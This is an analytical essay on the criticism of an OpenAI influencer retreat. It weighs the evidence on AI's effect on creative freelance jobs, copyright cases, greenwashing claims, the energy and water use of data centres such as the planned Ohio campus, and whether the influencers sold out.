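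An offshoot called Build American AI works on issues instead of candidates. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the group would spend millions of dollars advertising the industry's legislative agenda, chiefly federal rather than state regulation. WIRED has reported that the group also paid influencers.

Paying an influencer to promote a law is different from paying one to promote ChatGPT Work. Viewers can try ChatGPT Work and, if it is useless, lose some time and perhaps a month's subscription, but they cannot try out a federal AI law before deciding whether to support it. The law would also apply to people who never saw the video, including those who live near data centres. Viewers can easily guess who benefits from praise of ChatGPT, but they may not connect a video about competition with China to an AI company.

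From what is publicly known, the retreat was product promotion, and there is no sign that OpenAI asked its guests to discuss legislation. Brockman's support for a super PAC doesn't make the retreat part of that group's campaign. Still, Meredith Lynch's phrase "propaganda trip" is partly fair, because people who come to like ChatGPT may also become less supportive of restrictions on OpenAI. The company could benefit politically from the retreat even if no one planned it.

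### Anthropic's dinner and Microsoft's Super Bowl trip

Other AI companies had already entertained influencers. Anthropic reportedly held a dinner to promote its chatbot, Claude, and in February 2026 Microsoft took influencers to the Super Bowl to promote its AI assistant, Copilot. Quartz, The Next Web and The Week mention both events, apparently relying on TechCrunch. According to The Next Web, neither event drew a reaction like the one to OpenAI's retreat.

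Anthropic may well have drawn less criticism because its event was smaller. A dinner lasts one evening and gives guests less to film than two days at a resort. Size is less useful for explaining Microsoft's case, because the number of influencers at the Super Bowl is not public.

The Next Web favored visibility as the explanation, which it credited to an unnamed startup. Anthropic had kept its dinner subtle, while OpenAI had a glowing logo at the end of the table. But Microsoft's trip doesn't fit this explanation well, because the Super Bowl is one of the most public events in the United States, unless its guests posted mainly about the football. Criticism also adds to visibility, and many people heard of OpenAI's retreat only because others were making fun of it.

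The setting clearly shaped the jokes, and a stadium would have led to different ones. Expense alone seems a weaker explanation, since Super Bowl tickets are also expensive.

Dislike of OpenAI in particular could also account for the difference. Critics had brought up its deals in Ohio and with the Pentagon. General dislike of AI companies can't be the explanation, since Anthropic and Microsoft are AI companies too.

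Timing may have mattered as much as any of these. Microsoft's trip took place about six months before OpenAI's. When OpenAI's guests arrived in the Hudson Valley, the Ohio deal was in the news and New York had just imposed a one-year moratorium on building certain AI data centres, as Sataua noted.

The two earlier events suggest that not every AI company that hosts influencers will face a backlash on this scale. OpenAI's retreat differed from Microsoft's trip in setting, sponsor and timing, so comparing the two can't show how much each factor contributed. If Anthropic had hosted influencers in the same cabins in the same week, the reaction would have shown how much of the anger was about OpenAI.

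## The threat to creative jobs

One complaint about the guests would apply to Anthropic's dinner or Microsoft's football trip as much as to OpenAI's retreat. It concerns creative workers, meaning people who make text, images, music or video for pay, whether or not they have a following. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Generative AI replaces creative work that clients used to pay for.
2. AI companies trained it on creative workers' output without their consent and without paying them.
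3. Promoting generative AI speeds its adoption.
4. Influencers who promote it therefore harm people in their own trade.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the premise about training without consent. An illustrator who loses clients to a system trained only on licensed pictures has still lost them. Training without consent adds a grievance, because the illustrator has also helped build the competitor without pay.

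### Who made the argument

IBTimes UK gave the threat to creative jobs the most prominence, but the critics named elsewhere mostly made other objections. Charlee Remitz and Meredith Lynch, for example, both objected to data centres.

Summaries of the dispute do mention jobs, usually second or third in a list. The Next Web listed job losses after power bills and water among the public's worries, and Sataua mentioned copyright and labour as part of the context in which people now see any glossy AI campaign. Marketing-Interactive published a ranking of the criticism's causes by CARMA, a media analysis firm. OpenAI's use of influencers came first, followed by disappointment about AI's effect on society, then ethical concerns. The last two may include worries about creative jobs, but the ranking doesn't list those worries separately.

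The argument about creative jobs may be right, but it was a minor part of the reaction. It was much less prominent than the environmental argument, and few people made it under their own names.

### Work for writers, artists and video makers

In June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in an interview at Dartmouth that "some creative jobs maybe will go away". She added that perhaps they "shouldn't have been there in the first place" (Fortune, 2024).

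The website and the brochure that guests posted about are small jobs that a freelance designer could have charged for. But AI replaces paid work only when the user would otherwise have hired someone, and a guest trying out a product on a free trip probably wouldn't have hired anyone.

Economists have estimated how often AI replaces paid work by studying freelance platforms such as Upwork, where clients post jobs and freelancers bid for them. Clients there can stop hiring from one week to the next, so changes show up early. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes the usual method, difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how work changed for freelancers whose occupations were exposed to a new AI tool, then subtract the change for less exposed freelancers over the same period. If jobs for writers fell by 8% and jobs for the comparison group fell by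 3%, the estimated effect would be a drop of 5 percentage points. The method assumes that, without the AI tool, work would have changed equally for both groups.

The first studies covered the period just after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) cites a study of Upwork in which writers who still had work completed 4.7% fewer jobs and earned 5.1% less a month. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites Demirci and colleagues, who found a larger effect. Posts for writing and coding jobs that AI could automate fell 21% relative to those for more manual work, and posts for image creation fell 17%.

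The actual effects may differ less than these numbers do. The smaller numbers leave out writers who lost all their work, while a drop in job posts includes every job that clients decided not to offer. The timing of the study also matters for images. Liu and colleagues found no drop in image work after ChatGPT appeared, which is unsurprising because ChatGPT could produce only text at the time.

Skill doesn't seem to have protected freelancers much. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* describes evidence that better freelancers suffered less, but *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites research in which top-rated freelancers did no better than others and may have done worse. Job length made a clearer difference. Teutloff and colleagues, also cited in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, found that demand for writing and translation fell most for short jobs, which clients can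 most easily hand to a chatbot.

These studies measured the effects of tools that are now very old. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compared a sample of more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations with the jobs clients posted on Upwork. The table gives its figures for six kinds of creative work. The last column is calculated from the paper's reported changes in percentage points.

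| Kind of work | Share of ChatGPT conversations, January 2025 to June 2026 | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2026 | Relative change in Upwork share over one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 14.45% | 1.27% | −31% |
| Professional and business writing | 10.18% | 0.41% | −20% |
| Web and mobile design | 0.15% | 5.16% | −12% |
| Art and illustration | 5.91% | 1.10% | −11% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 2.30% | 10.47% | −1% |
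| Video and animation | 1.02% | 9.98% | +16% |

Writers have done worst. Content writing, such as blog posts and product descriptions, lost nearly a third of its share of Upwork job posts in a single year. The decline had started earlier, and between the first halves of 2023 and 2025, the number of content-writing job posts fell more than twice as fast as job posts overall. Illustrators lost some ground and graphic designers very little, while video makers gained. Web designers lost share although people rarely used ChatGPT for web design, so direct use of the chatbot can't explain every decline.

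Total posts on Upwork fell between 2023 and 2025, so a category that kept its share still lost work, and video grew less in absolute terms than its rising share suggests. The comparison also has no control group, and Chin and colleagues present it as descriptive. They work for OpenAI and Upwork, which would both benefit if people believed that AI leaves plenty of work for freelancers. The result for content writing is not flattering to OpenAI, though, which makes it easier to trust.

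The same report is more encouraging about freelancers who work with AI, whose projects were bigger but paid about the same per hour. Fixed-price projects involving AI had budgets about 52% higher than other projects of the same type posted in the same month. Hourly rates were only about 1.5% higher, but freelancers on hourly contracts worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. Some of the projects combined AI-generated video with editing and motion graphics, which a writer who used to earn a living from blog posts can't necessarily do.

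Artists' own accounts are gloomier than the Upwork data. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 illustrators, designers and other visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026, and checked portfolios or other evidence for most of them. Of those who answered, 54% said generative AI had reduced their income and 61% said it had disrupted their employment or business. A third said that clients or employers now expected work sooner. One art director wrote, "They fired me, so it has been a very hard pill to swallow."

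The sample almost certainly leans towards people with a grievance. Jiang and colleagues recruited mainly through social media and personal networks, offered no payment, and told people that the survey was about AI's effects on their work. They acknowledge that this could attract unhappy artists, and don't claim that the sample represents the profession. The 54% therefore isn't a reliable estimate of the share of all artists who have lost income. The survey is better evidence of how the harm happens, including to artists who don't use AI. Some of them now record themselves working so that they have proof if anyone accuses them of using it.

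The threat to voice actors is harder to assess because figures on their pay and bookings are scarce, but their fears are well documented. Video game performers in the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA were on strike from July 2024 to June 2025, largely over AI copies of their voices and movements.

The first premise is therefore true of some creative work, most clearly routine writing, but not of all of it.

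### Training data and the courts

The facts behind the second premise are mostly undisputed. AI companies trained their models on enormous numbers of works, most of them without their creators' permission. The companies reply that they didn't need permission because the training was fair use, an American legal doctrine that allows some copying of copyrighted works.

*The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, a survey of the cases by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, describes the critical question as whether AI models promote new expression or substitute for the works they were trained on. Evidence about whether creators are losing work could therefore matter in court as well as in arguments about influencers.

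American judges have so far given mixed answers. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, listed three rulings in a summary dated 30 July 2026:

- In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the court decided that the training was not fair use, and an appeal court heard arguments in June 2026. Ross had built a search tool for lawyers, which is some way from a chatbot that writes or draws.

- In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training a language model on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, which PYMNTS, citing Reuters, called the largest known copyright payout in American history.

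- In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge thought that such training would usually not be fair use. Meta won on that point anyway, because the authors' lawyers had argued their case poorly. A trial on other issues was still to come.

OpenAI's own main case is further behind. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and on 4 September 2026 all three asked the judge for a ruling ahead of a possible trial, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). Other news publishers have joined the litigation. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI counted 24 word-for-word reproductions in 20 million chat logs, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken. Both figures could be right, since OpenAI counted the chatbot's output and the publishers counted what the companies had copied.

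The United States (2026) filed its own brief on 1 September. It warned that misunderstanding fair use would hold back creative and scientific progress, and pointed to discoveries by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It also said its arguments applied to the related suits by book authors and publishers. A ruling is unlikely to have come before the last briefs, which were due on 6 November. The judge had set no hearing date when he fixed that deadline, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026).

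Even if the courts fully accepted OpenAI's argument that fair use meant it didn't need anyone's consent, part of the critics' complaint would remain, because creative workers could still reasonably feel that the company should have asked. If OpenAI lost, the freelancers in the Upwork data wouldn't necessarily benefit, because much freelance work belongs to the client who commissioned it. Compensation for a product description, for example, might go to the shop rather than the writer.

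### How much a guest's posts could matter

The third premise is plausible for advertising as a whole. OpenAI paid for influencers' posts long before the retreat, and it presumably wouldn't have continued if it thought they had no effect. Nobody seems to have measured how much one influencer's posts change the use of AI, but a rough calculation suggests they change it very little.

If 30 guests each made one post, each post had 5,000 views, and one viewer in a hundred started using ChatGPT as a result, OpenAI would gain 1,500 users. These figures are invented. The numbers of posts and views are in keeping with the trip (Maclang put the views of the guests' posts in the low thousands), but the share of viewers who start using ChatGPT is generous. OpenAI already had more than a billion weekly users, so the retreat would have added about one user for every 670,000. Most of those 1,500 people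 would never have hired a writer or designer.

The calculation leaves out some possible effects. OpenAI can pay to show a good video to millions of strangers, as it apparently did with Jean Tran's video about Codex. Career advisers also have followers who make brochures and presentations at work, and a convincing demonstration could persuade some of them to stop paying a freelancer. But the videos attacking the trip reached far more people than the trip's own posts, so the retreat may have put some people off.

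A critic could reasonably argue that no single advertisement does much and that everyone who takes part in a campaign shares responsibility for its total effect. Even so, 30 people's share of that effect is small. A publisher that stops commissioning articles does far more direct damage to writers than Grace McCarrick could do with a video.

### Whether influencers are in the same trade

Influencers sell attention and trust, whereas illustrators sell pictures to clients who may not know or care who drew them. Muse by Clios argued that OpenAI's guests were lending the company their credibility, which an influencer with an intellectual following has more reason to protect than one valued mainly for their appearance.

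The known guests included a former data scientist and an adviser on soft skills at work. The phrase "their own trade" only loosely describes their relationship to illustrators or novelists. It fits video editors better, since influencers also make videos and some hire people to help, and it fits best when the critic is another influencer.

People in creative trades also use AI while expecting it to hurt them. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, found that 21 used generative AI in their work and 16 said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for freelancers, with 13 in both groups. Use was most common in design and media, where 10 of 11 freelancers used it. By contrast, 85% of respondents to the survey by Jiang and colleagues never used generative AI in their work. Visual artists in rich countries who answer a survey about AI are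 probably much more willing to refuse it than freelancers who compete on price and speed. Critics who speak for "creatives" as a group are therefore speaking for people who disagree about using AI, though promoting the tools for a sponsor is still different from using them to keep up.

AI could affect influencers' own businesses in several ways, the most welcome of which is cutting their costs. An influencer can use it to draft scripts, suggest titles or design graphics that would otherwise take hours or require a freelancer. One of the Bangladeshi freelancers, Mostafizur Rahman, said that a logo used to take three to five days and that AI could now make one in 15 minutes at most. He gave this as a reason that "many are losing their jobs".

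Using AI to save on creative work can draw criticism if the audience notices. In late July 2026, viewers accused the YouTuber Hank Green of using ChatGPT to write a script because they thought they recognised its phrasing. Green denied it but admitted relying too much on AI for research, and he published a policy restricting his use of it, according to Axios.

AI also saves time for everyone else who posts, and viewers' time is limited. In a March 2026 survey of 307 American consumers by Gartner, a research and advisory company, half said that generative AI had made content worse, according to Insurance-Canada.ca's *Half of U.S. Consumers Say GenAI Has Made Content Quality Worse*. Gartner analyst Kate Muhl said that AI was increasing the amount of media people encounter "but not necessarily the value". Axios put the figure at 57% for millennials and Generation Z. That figure probably comes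 from the same survey, in which case it is based on quite a small group of people. The survey measured opinions about quality and can't show how many views influencers have lost to AI-made videos.

The most direct threat is a synthetic presenter, a computer-generated person who reads out a company's script. TikTok began offering such avatars to advertisers in 2024. Advertisers don't have to host an avatar at a retreat or worry that it will delete the video. There is no reliable count of how much sponsored work has moved to avatars, but the most exposed work is fairly clearly advertising aimed at people who don't know the presenter. When OpenAI paid to show Tran's video to people who had never heard of her, her relationship with her followers was worth little, and an avatar might have done nearly as well. An avatar would be much less useful for advice that draws on personal experience, such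 as how to get through a job interview.

AI companies still seem to want humans to recommend their products. Axios reported that Higgsfield, which sells AI video tools, has a team of ten that studies the audiences of the influencers it works with. OpenAI flew influencers to its retreat, although it could presumably have generated pictures of cheerful people in a meadow. Influencers who promote AI are probably in less immediate danger from it than content writers, which may partly explain why the cheerful posts annoyed people.

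### More people making more things

Defenders of AI reply that it lets more people make things. OpenAI made this case at an online event for its user community about three weeks before the retreat. In OpenAI's *Artists and AI* (2026), Eric Zhou, who had just finished a doctorate at Boston University, said that many people have ideas but lack the training or time to carry them out. Someone with a full-time job and a family can now produce a finished picture. Zhou said his research showed that once people no longer needed that training or time, novel ideas came faster and from a more diverse group of creators.

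Evidence suggests that output rises too. In *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (2024), Zhou and Dokyun Lee analysed more than 4 million works by over 50,000 users of an online art platform. Artists who adopted image generators became 25% more productive over time, and each view of their work was 50% more likely to earn a "favourite" from another user.

However, the study measured how much people produced and how well others liked it, while the critics' first premise is about paid work. The study and the premise can both be right. If many more people can make a decent illustration, the public gets more illustrations and hobbyists enjoy themselves, but people who sell illustrations face more competition. The gains and losses mostly fall on different people, so a rise in total output doesn't compensate an illustrator who has lost a client.

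Zhou also warned that markets could fill up with generic material. His research found that the average work became less novel, while the best became more novel. He expected a premium market to form for art with proof that a human made it. Only about 7% of the creators he studied used any AI tool, which would leave many people trying to sell in that market.

Some evidence suggests there is demand for work made without generative AI. Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,539 American consumers in October 2025, and half said they would prefer to do business with brands that don't use generative AI in advertising and other material aimed at consumers. 68% also said they frequently wondered whether what they saw was real. One illustrator and printmaker told Jiang and colleagues that the spread of AI art had "just brought me more customers".

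Gartner asked about a brand's public messages, so the 50% figure doesn't measure attitudes to OpenAI or to companies that use AI behind the scenes. It also reflects what people say they prefer rather than what they buy. Shoppers may not notice that a machine wrote a product description, and they may buy the cheaper product even if they do. On Upwork, where clients decide whether to spend their own money, the share of posts for content writers was still falling in the first half of 2026.

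## Data centres and the charge of greenwashing

Most of the jokes about the retreat depended on its setting. OpenAI had put its logo among trees and beehives while it was negotiating to rent one of the largest data centres in the world. SAN reported that an X user replied to a guest's photographs by saying the company hosting the summer camp was "actively harming wildlife and destroying nature".

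### What counts as greenwashing

The United Nations describes greenwashing as misleading people into believing that a company does more to protect the environment than it does. This requires an environmental claim, although pictures can help to make it. The FTC's 2012 Green Guides explain how American law on deceptive advertising applies to such claims. One example is an advertisement showing a laser printer in a bird's nest, on a branch in a dense forest, with the words "Buy our printer. Make a change." The FTC considers it deceptive because the picture and words together probably suggest that the printer is good for the environment, which the seller is very unlikely to be able to prove.

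The retreat had a forest setting, but none of the guests' posts that reporters quoted describes ChatGPT as good for the environment, and neither does OpenAI's statement. OpenAI would have made an environmental claim if it had presented the beehives as proof of its concern for pollinators. The closest thing to such a claim was the caption in Sataua's article about letting an AI assistant do the work, which included a leaf emoji. But the caption was about having more free time to enjoy the countryside, not about AI's effect on it.

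The public evidence doesn't support the charge of greenwashing in the strict sense. Some guests deleted posts before anyone had quoted them at length, so a guest may have made an environmental claim that no reporter recorded.

People also use "greenwashing" more loosely, for a company that surrounds itself with nature to seem wholesome while its business damages nature. The Next Web made a similar point when it argued that a nature retreat during a rush to build data centres "was never going to read as innocent". OpenAI fits this meaning fairly well, since it chose the resort and gave guests honey to take home, but so do carmakers that film advertisements on empty mountain roads. The looser charge is more serious the more damage the data centres do.

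### The Ohio data centre

Commenters brought up OpenAI's deal in Ohio before the company announced it on 17 August, about two weeks after the retreat (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI will rent roughly 8 gigawatts of computing capacity for 20 years at a campus in Pike County, in southern Ohio. One gigawatt is enough to power as many as 750,000 American homes, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). SB Energy, which is backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build, own and run the site.

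The $500 billion figure is a press estimate of the cost of building the whole campus. The News International's *OpenAI eyes major Ohio data center deal with Nvidia support* (2026), citing The Information, gave it as a minimum in June. Nelson, in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development in Pike County*, cites The New York Times for a cost of "as much as" $500 billion and notes that no official figure is public. Because the reports disagree on whether it is a minimum or a maximum, the figure is best treated as a rough guide. OpenAI starts paying only as finished capacity becomes available, so it doesn't have to find the money in advance. Bloomberg reports that Nvidia, which will supply the chips, is supporting the first phase with up to $105 billion.

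OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts, a tenth of the total, in 2028. The rest needs new power plants and transmission lines, and the whole project still depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing. The local terms were also unsettled in late November. Pike County (2026) wrote a summary dated 18 November and asked for public comments before reaching a definitive agreement with SB Energy. The summary proposes up to 17 buildings, each exempt from property tax for 15 years. In exchange, schools and other local bodies would receive $1.5 billion if all 17 are built.

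Much of the Ohio campus is on the grounds of an old uranium plant, so its electricity supply is a stronger reason for concern than forest clearing. Marcellus Drilling News' *OpenAI in Talks to Lease OH Data Center* describes a planned 9.2-gigawatt gas-fired power plant for the site, the largest in American history.

An efficient gas plant emits roughly 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so this plant would emit about 32 million tonnes a year if it ran constantly. No plant does, so the real total would be lower, but still large for one customer. Projections in the International Energy Agency's report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* imply that all the world's data centres now account for about 175 million tonnes a year.

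OpenAI's announcement makes environmental claims, so the strict test applies to it better than to the retreat. OpenAI says the cooling system will recirculate its water and that, once the system is filled, the site should need about as much water as an office building with a similar number of people. This claim is specific, and outsiders will eventually be able to check it because the company has promised to report water and energy use every year.

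The comparison leaves out any water that the new power plants need. OpenAI also says that the site will use much less water than the uranium plant did, but that is a low standard. It mentions natural gas without estimating the emissions. Nobody can yet say whether the claims are misleading, because the site hasn't been built. They still offer more support for a charge of greenwashing in the strict sense than photographs of a dinner do.

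### New York's pause on permits

The retreat took place in New York, where Governor Kathy Hochul had just restricted large data centres. Her executive order, signed on 14 July, was the first statewide measure of its kind in the United States. It stops the state's environmental agency from issuing discretionary permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more.

The order, which news reports called a one-year moratorium, has no fixed end date, as the law firm Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out. The pause lasts until state officials finish a study of how data centres affect the grid, the water supply, the air and nearby communities, which Hochul expects to take about a year. The exemptions include sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care or education. *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026),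 by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, warns against reading the order as a blanket ban.

Hochul said that progress shouldn't bring higher utility bills, depleted water supplies or noise, according to WAMC's *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026). Opponents said the moratorium would kill jobs and send investment to other states. Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* reports that by May developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to New York's grid, though developers everywhere propose more sites than they build.

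State legislators wanted to go further. In June they passed a bill that would impose a one-year moratorium on data centres of 20 megawatts or more and set new electricity and water rates for data centres, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*. The bill was still awaiting Hochul's decision on 2 September, according to *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026). Charlee Remitz also campaigned without pay in June, though it is unclear whether she did so for this bill.

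Neither measure affects the Ohio project, but both show that the commenters' worries were fairly mainstream by the time of the retreat, at least in New York.

### Twenty prompts a day and a one-gigawatt site

Defenders of AI often point out how little electricity a chatbot question uses, while critics point to the size of the new data centres, and both can cite accurate numbers.

If each ChatGPT prompt uses 0.3 watt-hours, someone who sends 20 a day uses about 2.2 kilowatt-hours a year. By Bloomberg's figure for homes per gigawatt, an American home uses roughly 11,700 kilowatt-hours a year, over 5,000 times as much. A one-gigawatt site running at full power, however, uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

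The table extends the calculation to longer tasks and to the Ohio campus. The last two rows use the simplifying assumption that the sites run at full power all year, and the Ohio row counts only the computers.

| Use of electricity | Kilowatt-hours in a year | Equivalent in American homes |
|---|---|---|
| One person, 20 text prompts a day at 0.3 Wh | 2.2 | 1/5,300 of a home |
| One person, 20 long tasks a day at 10 Wh | 73 | 1/160 of a home |
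| One person, 20 long tasks a day at 30 Wh | 219 | 1/53 of a home |
| A billion people, 20 text prompts a day each | 2.2 billion | 190,000 homes |
| One-gigawatt site | 8.8 billion | 750,000 homes |
| Ohio campus, 8 gigawatts | 70 billion | 6 million homes |

About a billion people use OpenAI's products every week. If each of them sent 20 text prompts a day, a quarter of a gigawatt would be enough to answer them, and the Ohio campus could supply 32 times that. OpenAI must therefore want most of that capacity for something other than short questions. OpenAI says it needs the site to train its most advanced models and meet growing demand.

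The per-prompt figure is a fair answer to someone who feels guilty about asking ChatGPT for a recipe, but it does little to answer people who live near a proposed data centre, because they object to the total.

The figure of 0.3 watt-hours is close to what companies have disclosed, although the disclosures are more than a year old. Brainpool AI's *The energy and greenhouse gas footprint of LLM inference* cites two. In August 2025 Google said the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, and explained its method. In June 2025 Sam Altman said the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, but did not explain how OpenAI had calculated this. Anthropic had published no figure.

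Outside estimates are close to these. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* gives a median of 0.31 watt-hours for large, efficiently run models, and concludes that some widely publicised estimates were 4 to 20 times too high. The IEA says that the energy a given task needs has been falling at least tenfold each year, so a simple question may well use much less by now.

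People are also giving AI much bigger jobs. An agent, software that plans and carries out a task in several steps, calls the model repeatedly. Ritchie estimates in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that agentic and long-reasoning tasks each use several to tens of watt-hours. The IEA gives a wider range, reporting that video generation, reasoning and agentic work can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text. The estimates differ partly because a "task" can take anywhere from a few minutes to many hours.

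Drafting a whole document with ChatGPT Work is probably closer to the long tasks in the table than to the short prompts. There seems to be no public figure for the product's energy use. But even at 30 watt-hours a task and 20 tasks a day, one person's use would be about 2% of a home's electricity.

The same sums give a rough idea of how much energy use the guests' posts might have added. In the earlier illustration, which used invented figures, the retreat brought OpenAI 1,500 new users. If each sent 20 text prompts a day, together they would use less than a third of one home's electricity. If each ran 20 long tasks a day at the higher figure, together they would use as much electricity as 28 homes. Critics who blamed the guests for data centres were blaming them for a very small part of a large total demand.

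### The totals, the water and the bills

Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the IEA. The agency expects them to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity.

The three per cent figure is a world average, and the load is unevenly spread. In an earlier analysis, the IEA expected data centres to account for almost half of the growth in American electricity demand up to 2030. That forecast is more relevant to residents of southern Ohio or the Hudson Valley than the world average is.

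Figures for water are scarcer and harder to compare. Disclosures listed by Brainpool AI give 0.26 millilitres per text prompt for Google and about 0.32 for OpenAI, so 20 prompts a day would use roughly two litres a year. But companies usually leave out indirect use, such as the water power plants need to generate the electricity. Evaporative cooling towers consume water continuously, whereas a closed system like the one OpenAI plans in Ohio mostly reuses it. Closed, air-cooled systems generally need more electricity, however. The source of the water also matters, since an amount that is trivial beside a large river can be a serious problem in a dry county.

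The IEA concludes that data centres don't necessarily raise electricity prices for households, but could in some places. A grid has large fixed costs, and where it has power to spare, a big new customer can help pay these and so lower prices. Where supply is already tight, serving that customer requires more power plants and lines, which everyone may end up paying for. The IEA considers data centres especially difficult to plan for because they are large, are built faster than power plants, and often ask for bigger connections than they use at first. If a utility builds for demand that never comes, its other customers may have to cover the cost.

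OpenAI has promised that the Ohio project will pay for its own energy and infrastructure, and that SB Energy will bear the full cost of the grid upgrades and new lines. If the contracts make these promises binding, they remove the most direct way a data centre can raise other people's bills. Bills could still rise indirectly, because the first 800 megawatts will rely largely on the existing network, and such a large new buyer could push up the regional price of power. A 9.2-gigawatt gas plant will also compete with other customers for fuel.

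New York officials are also working on the question of who pays. By the end of December 2026, they have to hold a technical conference on connecting very large users, and they have to publish proposals by 12 February 2027.

### The reply about TikTok

Megan Lieu answered the comments about data centres with "If you hate data centers you shouldn't use TikTok then", and added that this applied to any app. TikTok does run on data centres, as do Instagram, Reddit and X, where people were making the complaints. *New York State E.O. 62* (isoclivecivic, 2026) reports that New York's order lists streaming and cloud computing alongside AI as reasons for the growth in data centres.

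AI's share of data centres' electricity use is hard to establish. The IEA's report doesn't state it, but its growth rates set an upper limit. Total use grew by 17% in 2025, from about 415 terawatt-hours to 485, while use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. If AI-focused centres accounted for the entire increase of roughly 70 terawatt-hours, their use would have risen from about 141 terawatt-hours to 211, or 44% of the total. Their share could be higher only if other data centres used less electricity than the year before, which seems unlikely.

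The true share is probably well below the limit. If the other data centres had grown by 10%, for example, the AI-focused ones would have used only about 22% of the total. These figures cover only AI-focused data centres, and some AI runs in ordinary ones. AI use is also hard to separate from other computing because TikTok uses an older kind of AI to choose which videos people see.

Most data-centre electricity therefore probably still goes to sites that aren't AI-focused, which supports Lieu's point. Her reply is weaker against people who object to new construction, who have good reason to single out AI. In the example with 10% growth elsewhere, AI-focused sites account for about half of the increase in 2025, and at the upper limit they account for all of it. The IEA expects their electricity use to triple by 2030, while the total for all data centres doubles.

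Lieu's reply also doesn't compare TikTok's energy use with ChatGPT's or give numbers for either. Counting the phone and the network, an evening of videos may well use more electricity than a few text prompts, but it may use less than an afternoon of agentic tasks.

People can use an app and still object to a data centre or the terms a company proposes for it, just as a driver can object to a motorway through a village. Remitz had campaigned for regulations and restrictions, which concern where data centres go and who pays for them. New York's pause applies to streaming and cloud sites above 50 megawatts as well as to AI, so a TikTok user who supported it was also asking for limits on some of TikTok's own infrastructure.

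## Selling out, and the reply that they went to learn

Selling out means giving up a principle, or the independence an audience relies on, in return for money or perks. Critics accused OpenAI's guests of both. An influencer can lose her independence by taking gifts from a decent company, or keep it and still do wrong by helping a harmful company she sincerely admires.

### Whether followers could still trust the advice

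The complaint about independence has four steps:

1. Followers rely on an influencer's advice because they think it reflects her own judgement.
2. A valuable gift tends to make people think better of the giver, often without their noticing.
3. Followers can't tell how far the gift has changed what she says.
4. An influencer who accepts OpenAI's hospitality therefore gives her followers less reason to rely on her advice about AI.

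Most of the people who accused the guests of selling out were anonymous. According to SAN, followers of several guests felt the trip undermined career and technology advice they had treated as independent. One commenter called a guest a "loser sellout". CARMA, a media analysis firm quoted by Marketing-Interactive, also found considerable doubt about the campaign's authenticity and OpenAI's motives.

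The complaint is more serious for these guests than it would be for a fashion influencer. A follower might ask a career adviser whether to pay for ChatGPT or a rival, or whether to spend a month learning to use either. Bad advice would waste the follower's money and time, so a follower has good reason to get a second opinion if the adviser has accepted a free holiday from OpenAI.

The guests' best answer is that OpenAI didn't change their minds, because most of them seem to have liked AI already. But a gift can make a favourable opinion harder to drop. If ChatGPT Work proved unreliable in October, a guest who had thanked OpenAI for a lovely stay in August might not want to say so, because she would be criticising people who had been kind to her and might not be invited again.

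Many of the critics may also never have relied on the guests' advice. Megan Lieu said the hostile comments were on her TikTok post "specifically". She had far fewer followers there than on Instagram, and TikTok shows videos to many people who don't follow their creator, so many of her critics were probably strangers. Strangers could fairly call her a bad example, but she hadn't betrayed their trust.

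Disclosure helps because followers can take the gift into account, but it doesn't guarantee a friendly reception. Lieu called her stay a brand trip and got jokes about selling her soul. A guest who covers AI tools wrote that ChatGPT had flown him out, and his comments were mostly positive, at least among those still visible. The difference probably had more to do with their audiences than with disclosure.

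*OpenAI's influencer trip turns creator access into a trust test*, an article on the marketing site ContentGrip, argues that a sponsor can't simply borrow an influencer's credibility, because audiences reconsider it whenever they notice the commercial relationship. This is one site's interpretation, not a measurement of trust, but it fits Lieu's case. She was honest in naming OpenAI, and many of her commenters disliked the company.

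A vague disclosure can leave viewers worse informed than they realise. Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy group, quotes a WIRED report on two family influencers who made posts for Build American AI, an industry group that campaigns on legislation. Both labelled the posts as advertisements, but neither named the sponsor. One explained how AI kept her organised, then said it was important to "keep building it here in the US". A viewer who noticed the label might have guessed that an app company had paid. OpenAI's guests were mostly much more open, since the posts reporters quoted usually named OpenAI or ChatGPT.

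### The influencer cliff

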